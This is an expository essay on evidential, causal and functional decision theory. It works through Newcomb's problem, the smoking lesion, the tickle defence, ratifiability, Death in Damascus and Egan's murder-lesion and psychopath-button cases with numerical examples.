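# Functional and Evidential Decision Theory: Does Committing to a Decision Procedure Change What to Choose?

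## Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and the rules that divide over them (1969–1981)

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. In the method most of the field uses, the agent lists the outcomes an option might have, gives each a number for how much it wants that outcome (its utility), multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. It then takes the option with the highest sum. The method doesn't specify which probability to use. For most choices this doesn't matter, but it becomes a problem when an act is a sign of something it does not bring about.

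Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it, which in practice is the act one would be happiest to learn one had chosen. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. Most of the argument between them has been about two imaginary cases, Newcomb's problem, which involves money in boxes, and the smoking lesion, which involves cigarettes. Many people like EDT's answer to Newcomb's problem, but hardly anyone likes its answer to the smoking lesion. Some philosophers have hoped to keep the first answer without the second by having the agent choose a policy, or a whole procedure for deciding, instead of a single act.

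### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, thought up Newcomb's problem in 1960 but never published it. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from Newcomb's friend Martin Kruskal of Princeton, at a cocktail party according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published it in 1969.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, state Newcomb's problem with these figures. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, and box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has already left, and the contents of the boxes can no longer change. Let utility be proportional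 to dollars.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT works with conditional probabilities. The probability of X given Y, written P(X | Y), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of Y. Put less formally, throw away every possibility in which Y is false and ask how much of what remains has X in it. The value of an act *a* is then a sum over its possible outcomes *o*, where U(*o*) is the utility of the outcome:

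EDT: V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

This rule comes from Richard Jeffrey's 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. In *Decision*, Jeffrey restates it as the "desirability" of making a proposition true. Given that the agent takes one box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that the agent takes both, there is only a 1% chance that box B is full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

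The table also supports the opposite answer. Whether or not the million is in the box, taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more than taking one. One option dominates another when it is better in some states of the world and worse in none, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

Dominance arguments don't always work, though. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will have more fun not studying whether she is going to pass or fail, so she stays in bed. Her mistake is to treat the result as settled when it depends on whether she studies. Suppose her chance of passing is 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. With suitable utilities, studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying has one of −0.6. A dominance argument therefore needs states of the world that are independent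 of the act, and the dispute is over what "independent" means. If it means that the act is no evidence about the state, the argument for taking both boxes is as bad as the student's, because the agent's choice is excellent evidence about what is in box B. If it means that the act has no causal influence on the state, the argument works, because the choice doesn't affect what is in the box.

CDT builds in the causal reading. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, a letter he had written in May 1972, proposed replacing the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional:

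CDT: V(*a*) = Σ P(if *a* were done, *o* would result) × U(*o*)

Stalnaker's reason was that an act can raise the probability of a good state without doing anything to produce it, and "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to act. He applied the formula to Nozick's puzzle and took both boxes. He also noticed an odd consequence. A rational agent who has taken both boxes should bet that the million isn't there, though if she had taken only one, she should have bet that it was. She still has nothing to regret, because a different choice would have changed the fair odds but not whether the million was there.

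Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the same idea in 1978. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, objects that such "if I were to" statements sometimes fail to track causes, and other versions of CDT do not rely on them. In David Lewis's version, the agent lists hypotheses about how outcomes depend on what she does and weights them by their unconditional probabilities, not their probabilities given the act. All these versions favor two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Let *p* be the agent's probability that box B is full. Her choice does not affect whether the box is full, so one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

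The causal side has another argument, which the textbook chapter traces to Nozick. Suppose a friend helped to fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would leave the agent better off. She will signal "both" whether box B is empty or full. The agent knows this before any signal arrives, so following EDT means ignoring the advice she knows a better-informed friend would give. One-boxers usually reply that they are the ones who go home rich, but that argument has enough difficulties to need separate treatment.

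EDT can favour one box even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the predictor is right with probability *q* whichever way the agent chooses, EDT favours one box when *q* × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which happens when *q* is above 0.5005. Lewis (1979) derived this threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* and argued that the prediction need not come before the choice, and that nobody has to make one. The problem requires only a process that the agent can't influence and whose result is a slightly better guide to the agent's choice than a coin flip. Another person in the same position will often serve. Lewis therefore counts the prisoners' dilemma as a Newcomb problem, because each prisoner's choice to betray or cooperate is a weak predictor of the other's.

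The problem may change when the predictor is almost perfect. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that only a simulation of the chooser's thoughts could be that accurate. On a functionalist view of consciousness, anything that runs the right process has the experience, so the chooser couldn't tell whether she was the original or the simulation. If she might be the simulation, her choice might cause the million to go into the box, and CDT too would favour one-boxing. Neal takes both boxes when the predictor is good but not almost perfect. The standard 99% accuracy doesn't clearly belong to either case. The simplest reading is the one Lewis would give, that the predictor is highly reliable in an ordinary way and the choice has no causal effect on what is in the box.

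Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate about the answer without a consensus. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds it obvious what to do, but that "these people seem to divide almost evenly". Readers of Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* favored taking one box by about 5 to 2, according to Slate. Newcomb was a one-boxer himself, and Benford (2010), who worked with him, remembers him asking "why fight a God-like being?"

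### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion case grew out of a real dispute. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged researchers to take seriously the possibility that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and that some gene inclines people to smoke and separately makes them prone to the disease. Such a gene would be a common cause of smoking and cancer, so the two would be correlated without either causing the other. Tobacco companies liked the idea, presumably because they expected people who believed it to go on smoking. The textbook chapter points out that someone who believed it and followed EDT would quit anyway.

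Stalnaker's 1972 letter describes a man who wonders whether to smoke and thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a shared genetic disposition explains the statistics. The example became standard in later work, including Gibbard and Harper's paper and Brian Skyrms's book *Causal Necessity* (1980). In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the hidden condition is an arterial lesion. People with the lesion tend to love smoking, and 99% of them get fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at 1,000 and avoiding cancer at 1,000,000, and she can't tell directly whether she has the lesion.

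These payoffs don't determine how strongly smoking indicates the lesion, so we also need to specify a population. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and 80% of those with it and 20% of those without it feel a desire to smoke. Suppose also that people smoke if and only if they feel this desire.

Of 1,000 such people, 500 have the lesion, and 400 of those smoke. Of the 500 without it, 100 smoke. That makes 500 smokers, of whom 397 will get cancer (396 with the lesion and 1 without). The 500 non-smokers include 100 with the lesion and 400 without, and 103 of them will get cancer (99 with the lesion and 4 without). So the probability of cancer is 79.4% given smoking and 20.6% given abstaining.

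An agent who follows EDT, and who for the moment ignores whether she feels the desire, calculates her expected values from those two numbers. Smoking is worth 0.206 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 207,000, and refraining is worth 0.794 × 1,000,000 = 794,000, so she refrains. The gap in cancer rates is 58.8 percentage points, and any gap above 0.1 points would have been enough to outweigh the pleasure of smoking.

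An agent who follows CDT uses her overall 50% probability of cancer for both options, because smoking doesn't change it. Smoking is worth 501,000 and refraining 500,000, so she smokes.

| | Value of smoking | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, ignoring the desire | 207,000 | 794,000 |
| CDT | 501,000 | 500,000 |
| Either rule, for an agent certain she has the lesion | 11,000 | 10,000 |
| Either rule, for an agent certain she lacks it | 991,000 | 990,000 |

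The bottom two rows show why EDT's verdict is so uncomfortable. Once the agent knows whether she has the lesion, her smoking is no further evidence about cancer, because the lesion screens off smoking from cancer. EDT and CDT then agree that she should smoke. So the EDT agent would smoke if she learned that she had the lesion, and also if she learned that she didn't, yet she refrains because she doesn't know which. Jeffrey wrote that, on Fisher's hypothesis, smoking is bad news for smokers but not bad for their health. He found the same reversal with different numbers for Fisher's gene. Before the agent knows whether she has the gene, quitting is ahead of continuing by 1.8 units of desirability. Once she is certain, continuing is ahead, by 4.2 units if she has the gene and 4.96 if she doesn't.

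Lewis gave the complaint its best-known wording in a 1981 paper, reprinted as Lewis (1988), *Causal decision theory*, where he wrote that EDT commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". An agent who follows this policy arranges to receive good signs about matters she can't control. The smoker who quits because of EDT gives up something she enjoys and is exactly as likely to fall ill as before.

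Jeffrey came to doubt that the case involves a decision at all. He argued that if a gene fixes the odds that someone will go on smoking, then a smoker who believes in the gene is mostly finding out how her mind is already made up. That conclusion seems hasty for the population above, where the lesion produces a desire to smoke and people smoke because they do whatever the desire inclines them to. The set-up still allows an agent to feel the desire and then think about it.

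### Why one answer seemed to commit an agent to the other

Gibbard and Harper argued that nobody can consistently take one box and also smoke, tempting as that combination is. As Yudkowsky and Soares report the argument, the two cases have the same structure. A background process that the agent's act can't affect settles whether she gets the big prize. She then decides whether to take a small sure gain, and taking it is a sign that she won't get the big prize. If that sign is a reason to leave the thousand dollars, it is also a reason not to smoke, and if her inability to affect the prize is a reason to smoke, it is also a reason to take both boxes. The consistent choices are therefore to take one box and not smoke, or to take both boxes and smoke.

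The resemblance is exact enough to write down as a translation.

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| A disposition to take both boxes | The lesion |
| A prediction of two-boxing | Cancer |
| Box B is full | The agent lives |
| Taking both boxes | Smoking |
| Taking box B only | Refraining |

Yudkowsky and Soares complete the translation by making smoking a perfect sign of the lesion, rather than the 80% sign it is in the population above. The EDT values are then 11,000 for smoking and 990,000 for refraining, the same as for two-boxing and one-boxing. Most causal decision theorists have used the parallel to argue against one-boxing. They argue that refraining is plainly silly, so one-boxing must be silly too, however well one-boxers tend to do.

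The argument is sound for EDT and CDT. EDT uses only the probabilities, CDT also uses the direction of causation, and the translation preserves both. To treat the cases differently, a rule would have to use some other fact about them, and there are at least two candidates.

One difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion is the source of the correlation. The predictor makes her forecast by working out how the agent will decide, which a lesion does not do. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, uses this difference. An agent following FDT chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision function wherever it is computed or accurately modelled.

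The other is how much of the correlation remains given what the agent knows about herself. Neal counts a case as a true Newcomb problem only if nothing the chooser knows, including how her deliberation is going, should alter her confidence that the prediction matches her choice. The smoking case doesn't obviously meet this condition. Defenders of EDT have replied, in what came to be called the tickle defence, that an agent who notices her own craving has already learned most of what she could have inferred from her smoking.

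### Acts, policies and procedures

So far the agent has been choosing a single act, such as lighting this cigarette or taking box B alone. A policy assigns an act to each possible observation. In the smoking case, the agent observes whether she feels the desire to smoke, so there are four policies: always smoke, never smoke, smoke only with the desire, and smoke only without it. Everyone in the background population follows the third. In Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing useful before she chooses, so her two policies coincide with her two acts. If box B were transparent, she would again have four policies.

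A procedure is the rule that selects acts or policies. EDT and CDT are procedures, and so is the habit of doing whatever one feels like. An agent can ask what would happen if she decided by a different procedure, or what would happen if her current procedure gave a different answer. These questions are easy to confuse, but Yudkowsky and Soares state explicitly that FDT involves only the second.

There is some reason to expect that evaluating policies or procedures instead of acts would change the verdict, at least for the cigarettes. The 79.4% cancer rate comes from people who smoked because they craved it. None of them had settled on smoking whether or not they felt a craving, so the figures don't show how common the lesion is among people who have. For someone who has, smoking might not be evidence of the lesion.

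But suppose the lesion also makes people slightly more inclined to adopt policies that allow smoking, or to find the arguments for such policies convincing. Then adopting such a policy is bad news, just as smoking was, and an agent who chooses policies by how good the news would be faces the same problem again. Whether moving from acts to policies or procedures helps therefore depends on whether the lesion also influences how the agent chooses to decide, which would make that choice evidence that she has the lesion.

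## Noticing one's own desire before acting

The smoker in the last section compared the cancer rates for smokers and non-smokers and asked which group she would rather be in, without using anything she knew about herself. Presumably she can tell whether she wants a cigarette. According to the tickle defence, this knowledge is enough to make EDT recommend smoking, and she can go on choosing single acts as before.

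Ellery Eells set out the tickle defence in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) and revised it in 1984. Jeffrey had his own version, and Arif Ahmed defended the argument again in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). The name comes from a thought experiment that Khan retells in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023). An agent facing Newcomb's problem feels a tickle in his little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Once he has attended to his finger, his choice gives him no further evidence about the box, so if he follows EDT, he takes the extra $1,000.

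### From the lesion to the desire to the act

In the smoking case, the desire takes the place of the tickle. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and the agent can feel that she wants to. Of the 500 people in the population who feel the desire, 400 have the lesion, so she should raise her probability of having it from 50% to 80%. This is bad news, but she gets it before she acts. She then learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking or abstaining, because the lesion can influence her act only through a desire she already knows about.

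Khan puts the reasoning in symbols. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C the hidden cause and A the act. If C affects the act only through what T describes, then

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so

P(C | T and A) = P(C | T and not A)

The first line concerns what leads to the act. EDT needs only the second, which concerns what the act is evidence of. With the numbers from the last section, an agent who feels the desire has a cancer risk of 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794 whichever act she chooses. Refraining has an expected value of 206,000 and smoking 207,000, so she smokes.

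| What the agent knows | P(lesion) if she smokes | P(lesion) if she refrains | Value of smoking | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her desire | 0.8 | 0.2 | 207,000 | 794,000 |
| That she feels the desire | 0.8 | 0.8 | 207,000 | 206,000 |
| That she does not feel it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 795,000 | 794,000 |

The 0.8 in the middle row for a person who feels the desire and refrains comes from the agent's belief about how the lesion works. Nobody has counted lesions among such people, because everyone in the population who feels the desire smokes. If the agent thought that people who resist a craving tend not to have the lesion, she would use a lower figure, and EDT might again advise her to refrain. So the defence relies on a causal belief, though EDT can treat it like any other belief. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) quotes a passage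 in which Eells openly assumes both that the common cause works through the agent's beliefs and desires and that the agent believes it does.

Eells also thought the defence worked without a physical sensation such as a craving. A rational agent acts on her beliefs and desires, so a hidden cause that influences a rational act must influence those first. Eells called her knowledge of these beliefs and desires a "metatickle". Once she has it, her act should give her no further evidence of any common cause, just as smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion once she has noticed the craving.

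### How much self-knowledge it takes

The defence assumes that the hidden cause affects the agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires, and that she knows what these are. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on Ahmed's book, finds the second assumption much harder to defend than the first.

Against the first, *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* describes a case from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in which the gene also affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. An agent who knows all her desires would then still learn something from seeing herself smoke. Ahmed replies that such an agent chooses only whether to try to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. The post accepts this reply, which seems right. A cause might also affect the agent's decision rule. Eells set this possibility aside because he expected her training and the other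 sources of her rationality to overwhelm the cause's influence.

The second assumption matters because the stakes are so lopsided. Let *s* be the agent's probability of having the lesion if she smokes and *r* her probability if she refrains, both given everything she knows about herself. Her risk of cancer is 0.01 plus 0.98 times her probability of having the lesion, so for EDT

V(smoking) − V(refraining) = 1,000 − 980,000 × (*s* − *r*)

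Refraining has the higher expected value when *s* − *r* exceeds 1,000/980,000, or about a tenth of a percentage point. Khan derives the general threshold. If the small sure gain is worth *c* and the good and bad states differ in value by *a* − *b*, EDT gives up the sure gain only when the probability of the good state differs between the two acts by more than *c*/(*a* − *b*).

A shift of a tenth of a percentage point in the agent's confidence about her desire can be enough to make her refrain under EDT. Suppose she is 99% sure that what she feels is the desire to smoke rather than, say, boredom. Smoking would raise her confidence to 99.1%, and refraining would lower it to 98.9%. The lesion is 60 percentage points more likely with the desire than without it, so her probability of having the lesion differs by 0.12 points between the two acts. Under EDT, that difference is worth 1,176, which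 exceeds the 1,000 for the pleasure of smoking, so she refrains.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the smoking example in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, avoiding cancer matters only ten times as much as smoking, so evidential decision theory advises against smoking only if the act shifts the agent's estimate of her cancer risk by more than ten percentage points. An agent with ordinary self-knowledge might well know her desires well enough to keep the shift below that. But with the payoffs that make the smoking lesion match Newcomb's problem, she would have to know her own mind almost perfectly.

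### Lewis's objection

Lewis made the complaint in his 1981 paper. He granted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, at least if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he also asked "what choice would be rational for the partly rational agent" (quoted by Huttegger). Such an agent may not know exactly how strong her desires are before she acts, or something besides her beliefs and desires may influence her choices. Either way, she can face a mild version of Newcomb's problem, and EDT will give her the advice that the defence was supposed to rule out.

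Huttegger replies that every decision theory makes demands that real people can't meet. An agent who follows CDT needs probabilities for hypotheses about what depends causally on what, and these may be just as hard to obtain. He argues that to compare the two theories at their best, we should consider agents who can carry them out. He also cites Stalnaker, who found it unclear how anyone could act on beliefs she had no access to. If a belief is unconscious, the belief that one has it may be unconscious too.

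If a smoker misjudges how badly she wants a cigarette, even a small mistake can reverse what EDT recommends, but her mistake makes no difference to what CDT recommends. So Huttegger's reply seems fair as a defence of comparing ideal agents, but it doesn't answer Lewis's point for agents who aren't ideal.

Ahmed, following Paul Horwich, suggests that an agent who didn't know her own beliefs and desires couldn't apply a decision rule at all. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* calls this confused. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the act that maximises expected utility given her beliefs and desires, and she might do that reliably without knowing what they are. Huttegger thinks of a decision theory as a guide that the agent consults, and to use it she does need to supply her beliefs and desires as inputs. The disagreement is partly about whether a decision theory is supposed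 to be a requirement on what an agent chooses or a guide she uses to choose.

Ahmed also argues that the agent will gain any missing self-knowledge by deliberating. As she leans towards smoking, she becomes confident that she will smoke, infers that she must want to, and so learns nothing more from the act. The post answers that this never happens in time to affect her choice. While she is only fairly confident that she will smoke, smoking is still bad news. Once she is certain, she would learn nothing new from smoking, but she has already decided, and the value of refraining is undefined because it is conditional on her refraining, to which she gives probability zero.

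Another of Ahmed's arguments requires less self-knowledge. Suppose EDT advises against smoking, and the agent knows that smoking is the worse news and that this will be her reason if she refrains. Refraining then shows only that she is inclined to follow EDT, which has nothing to do with the lesion, so refraining isn't good news. The post's counterexample is a gene that causes a desire to smoke so strong that carriers prefer smoking with cancer to abstaining without it. Carriers smoke, as EDT recommends. For an agent who lacks the gene but can't tell how strong her desire is, refraining would be excellent news. She doesn't know her preferences well enough to know that smoking is bad news for her, so Ahmed's argument doesn't apply, and EDT still advises her not to smoke.

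### Ratifiable decisions

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey tried a different repair, which relies on the agent's knowledge of her decision and not of her desire. The agent supposes that she has decided on an option. On that supposition she works out the value of carrying out each of her options, including those she has decided against. If the option she decided on still comes out best, it is ratifiable. She repeats the test for each option and chooses one that passes. In symbols, with D*a* for the decision to do *a*, option *a* is ratifiable if, for every option *b*,

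V(*a* | D*a*) ≥ V(*b* | D*a*)

For this to make sense, she has to be able to imagine deciding on one thing and doing another. Suppose again that she ignores her desire, so that the probability of the lesion is 0.8 if she decides to smoke and 0.2 if she decides to refrain. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor has forecast the decision with 99% accuracy.

| Supposed decision | Value of then smoking, or taking both boxes | Value of then refraining, or taking box B only | Ratifiable? |
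|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 207,000 | 206,000 | Yes |
| Refrain | 795,000 | 794,000 | No |
| Take both boxes | 11,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Take box B only | 991,000 | 990,000 | No |

Given the decision, the act adds no further evidence, so the options differ only by the small sure gain. The agent therefore smokes and takes both boxes. This is a strange result for an evidential theorist to want, because the decisions that fail the test would be much better news. Someone who likes EDT because one-boxers end up rich has no obvious reason to accept that result.

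Sometimes no option passes. In Death in Damascus, a case from Gibbard and Harper, a woman in Damascus meets Death, who tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted where she will be and arranged to be there. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. In Khan's version, survival is worth 10 and making the journey reduces the total by 1. Suppose Death is right 99% of the time. If we suppose she has decided to stay, staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing 8.9. If we suppose she has decided to flee, fleeing is worth −0.9 and staying 9.9. She would want to reverse either decision. Ordinary EDT avoids this problem and recommends staying, because she will probably die in either town and staying spares her the journey.

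She has a ratifiable option if she can randomise. Suppose she lets a chance device send her to Aleppo with a probability of about 0.45, and Death can foresee the odds but not the result. Staying and fleeing are then equally good, so she has no reason to change her plan. Khan points out that this is the Nash equilibrium of a game between the woman and Death, a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on alone. Without such a device, ratificationism rules out every option and gives her no way to choose.

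More than one option can be ratifiable, but in an example from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* only one is. An agent may take a red box, a green box or a transparent box containing £100. The contents of the red and green boxes depend on which box an infallible demon predicted she would take. If it predicted red, the red box holds £120 and the green £130. If it predicted green, the red box holds £90 and the green £70. If it predicted transparent, both hold £100. Red is not ratifiable, because an agent who had decided on it would rather have green. Green is not ratifiable either, because an agent who had decided on it would rather have either of the other boxes. The transparent box is ratifiable, because no other box is worth more once she has decided on it.

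If she can randomise, and the demon foresees only the odds, then taking red with probability two-thirds and green with probability one-third is also ratifiable, and is worth £110. Ratifiability alone doesn't determine whether she should take this mixture or the transparent box. She could add a rule to take the most valuable ratifiable option, which here is the mixture. But plain EDT would have her take the red box, which would contain £120.

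### Whether EDT then takes both boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the tickle defence and ratification both make EDT smoke and also take two boxes. The table above supports this for ratification. The claim is less clear for the tickle defence, because nobody facing Newcomb's problem has a craving that reveals the prediction. Eells argued that the predictor must have relied on something in the agent that also causes her choice, and that this common cause can affect a rational choice only through beliefs and desires she can know.

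Brian Skyrms examined whether thinking the problem through would give her that knowledge. In his model, which Huttegger reconstructs, she starts with some probability of taking both boxes and moves towards whichever act currently has the higher value. As she becomes surer of what she will do, her choice makes less difference to the probability of the million, and it makes none once she is certain. If she begins undecided, the difference is large, so she moves towards taking one box. She stops when the difference has fallen to 0.001, Khan's threshold for these payoffs, because the two acts are then equally good. By then she is nearly sure to take one box, but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", as Skyrms put it. Only an agent who began close to taking both boxes ends up certain of taking them.

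In 1984 Eells answered that an agent who needs to reach a decision won't stay in this state. Huttegger objects that the beliefs and desires EDT works with don't include a sense of urgency, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory. He instead drops the assumption that the agent stops learning about herself when the two acts are tied. The difference therefore keeps shrinking, and once it falls below 0.001 she reverses course and ends up taking both boxes.

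This comes close to assuming what the tickle defence set out to prove, that reflection removes the correlation. Huttegger accepts that it won't always do so, because an agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she could ever find out, and she may then take one box. He says she lacks "integrity", because she thinks that something other than her beliefs, her desires and her decision rule affects what she does. Khan adds that EDT and CDT can disagree in Death in Damascus even when reflection removes the correlation. If the two conditional probabilities move towards each other at the same rate, an agent who starts out thinking Death equally reliable about both towns ends up certain that she will stay, while CDT gives her no stable answer.

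*Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, a 2017 post, argues that EDT agrees with CDT when the agent randomises. The agent chooses probabilities for her acts, and a chance device picks one. If she knows those probabilities and only the device determines the act, the act is no evidence about anything earlier. Every act also has a nonzero probability, so its value is always defined. EDT and CDT then both recommend taking two boxes and defecting in the prisoners' dilemma. The argument holds even if one adds a variable for the result of the agent's algorithm, which the predictor also computes, because an agent with enough self-knowledge in effect knows that result. It fails if the predictor can predict the device's outcome or if a hidden cause can influence the device.

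Ahmed uses the defence for the smoking lesion but disagrees that it carries over to Newcomb's problem, where he thinks EDT still takes one box. He also thinks that some real prisoners' dilemmas between similar people are Newcomb problems in which EDT cooperates. An example from *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* suggests why one might agree with him. A person has swallowed a pill that stops her forming memories for a few minutes. She can take an opaque box, or that box and a transparent one with $10 in it, and the money goes to her favourite charity. The experimenter says that she faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that the opaque box contains $1,000 if and only if she took only the opaque box yesterday.

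She knows that she wants the charity to have the money. She can't infer from this what she did yesterday, since people who take one box and people who take both want the same thing. She could infer it from the result of her current reasoning, but she doesn't have that result yet. The smoker, by contrast, has her craving before she starts to deliberate. If this is right, EDT can recommend both smoking and taking one box, the combination that Gibbard and Harper thought nobody could consistently choose. Jeffrey would say that she does know the result by the end of deliberation, and that she acts on the beliefs she has then. So the answer depends on whether EDT should use what she knows while she is still deciding or what she knows once she has decided.

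### A case with no common cause

Vassend argues in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (*Ergo*, 2022) that even if the tickle defence succeeds wherever a common cause is at work, it doesn't make EDT reason as CDT does in general. In the paper's example, someone has a computer that usually works but occasionally freezes. She has no technical skill and no repair shop nearby. She reasons that leaving the computer alone won't change how likely it is to work, and that tinkering will make it less likely, so she leaves it alone.

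Vassend argues that EDT can't reproduce this reasoning. In terms of evidence, her first claim is that the probability of the computer working given that she leaves it alone equals its overall probability of working, and her second is that the probability given that she tinkers is lower. These can't both be true, because the overall probability is an average of the two, weighted by how likely she is to do each. Suppose the computer works with probability 0.9 if she leaves it alone and 0.5 if she tinkers, and there is a 10% chance that she will tinker. The overall probability is then 0.86, and leaving the computer alone raises it to 0.9.

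Conditioning on a common cause doesn't help, because there isn't one. Vassend's formal example is a mechanism that works when its two parts are in the same state. The second part usually follows the first, but forcing it into a fixed state breaks that connection, and the mechanism then works only about half the time. In CDT, leaving the mechanism alone means not changing anything, so both of the agent's claims are true.

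The proof needs the agent to give tinkering a nonzero probability, an assumption Vassend doesn't state. If she is certain that she will leave the computer alone, the overall probability equals the probability given that she leaves it alone, and the two claims are consistent. An agent who is still deliberating is unlikely to be that certain, so the omission may not matter much in practice.

The more serious difficulty for Vassend's objection is that EDT still recommends the right act, since leaving the computer alone gives 0.9 and tinkering gives 0.5. A defender of EDT can also say that hearing she won't tinker is mildly good news about the computer, which doesn't seem absurd. Vassend replies that a decision theory should also explain why the act is best, and that doing nothing shouldn't count as improving the computer's prospects. The defender could instead keep two sets of probabilities,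 one for the computer undisturbed and one for the computer given each of her acts. Vassend thinks this gives up too much. If an evidential theorist may build her probabilities from causal assumptions, she could set the probability of cancer given smoking equal to the probability of cancer if someone were made to smoke. She would then recommend smoking without needing a tickle, but it would be hard to say how her theory differed from CDT.

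## When acting would reveal a bad character

The smoking lesion gives its carriers cancer whether or not they smoke. Andy Egan devised cases in which a hidden trait does harm only if the agent acts, and in these cases CDT's advice, rather than EDT's, looks wrong. *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005, published in the *Philosophical Review* in 2007) describes two of them, the murder lesion and the psychopath button.

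### The murder lesion and the psychopath button

Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. Her life will be much better if she hits him and much worse if she misses, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts. She has a good gun and thinks that if she were to shoot, she would probably hit. But she knows of a brain lesion that makes people attempt murder and then spoils their aim. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most of them miss.

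In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2011) supposes that one person in five has the lesion. Of people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of people without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Hitting is worth 10, missing −30 and not shooting 0. Out of 1,000 people, 160 with the lesion and 80 without it shoot, so two-thirds of the shooters miss. EDT uses that fraction as the chance of missing and values shooting at −16.7. CDT uses the 20% of all people who have the lesion as the chance of missing and values shooting at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2.

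In the second case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live in a world with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. The following payoffs are illustrative.

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −100 | +10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

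Suppose Paul initially thinks there is a 5% chance that he is a psychopath. Under CDT, the expected value of pressing is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5, which is better than the 0 from not pressing, so it seems he should press. Suppose also that 95% of people who press are psychopaths. Under EDT, the expected value of pressing is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5, so he should not press.

Egan thinks it would be irrational for Mary to shoot or for Paul to press. He reports that some people have no clear intuition about Mary but that nearly everyone agrees about Paul, and his argument needs only one of the cases to work. *Egan and Agents*, a later paper on the same problem, mentions informal polls of philosophers without training in decision theory, which strongly supported his judgment about Paul.

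### Why the evidence seems to matter here

Let *p* be the agent's probability of having the hidden trait. In the smoking case, smoking is worth 1,000 more than refraining, and *p* makes no difference to this. For the button,

V(pressing) − V(not pressing) = 10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10 − 110*p*

Unlike smoking, pressing isn't a dominant option. Pressing is better only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9.1%, so the choice depends on whether Paul uses 5% or 95%.

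This is why many people who reject EDT in the smoking case agree with it here. They object that the smoker who quits gives up a pleasure for good news about something she can't change. Paul can't change whether he is a psychopath either, but if he is one, leaving the button alone saves his life. Pressing would give him evidence about what pressing will cause, and someone who thinks only the effects of an act matter should want to take that into account. Egan's principle is that, with two options, it is irrational to choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome (though a small chance of a large enough prize can justify it). He still thought the smoking lesion refuted EDT, so he rejected both EDT and CDT and wished he had another theory to offer.

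*Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, an online post, turns one kind of case into the other by changing a single causal link. In the modified version, the gene still makes people smoke, but it leads to cancer only by making smoking harmful. EDT advises against smoking in both versions, but this looks right only in the modified one. The post notes that CDT recommends smoking in the modified version only if the gene is uncommon. With the payoffs used for the smoking lesion, and cancer rates of 99% for smokers with the gene and 1% for everyone else, fewer than about one person in a thousand would have to carry the gene for CDT to recommend smoking.

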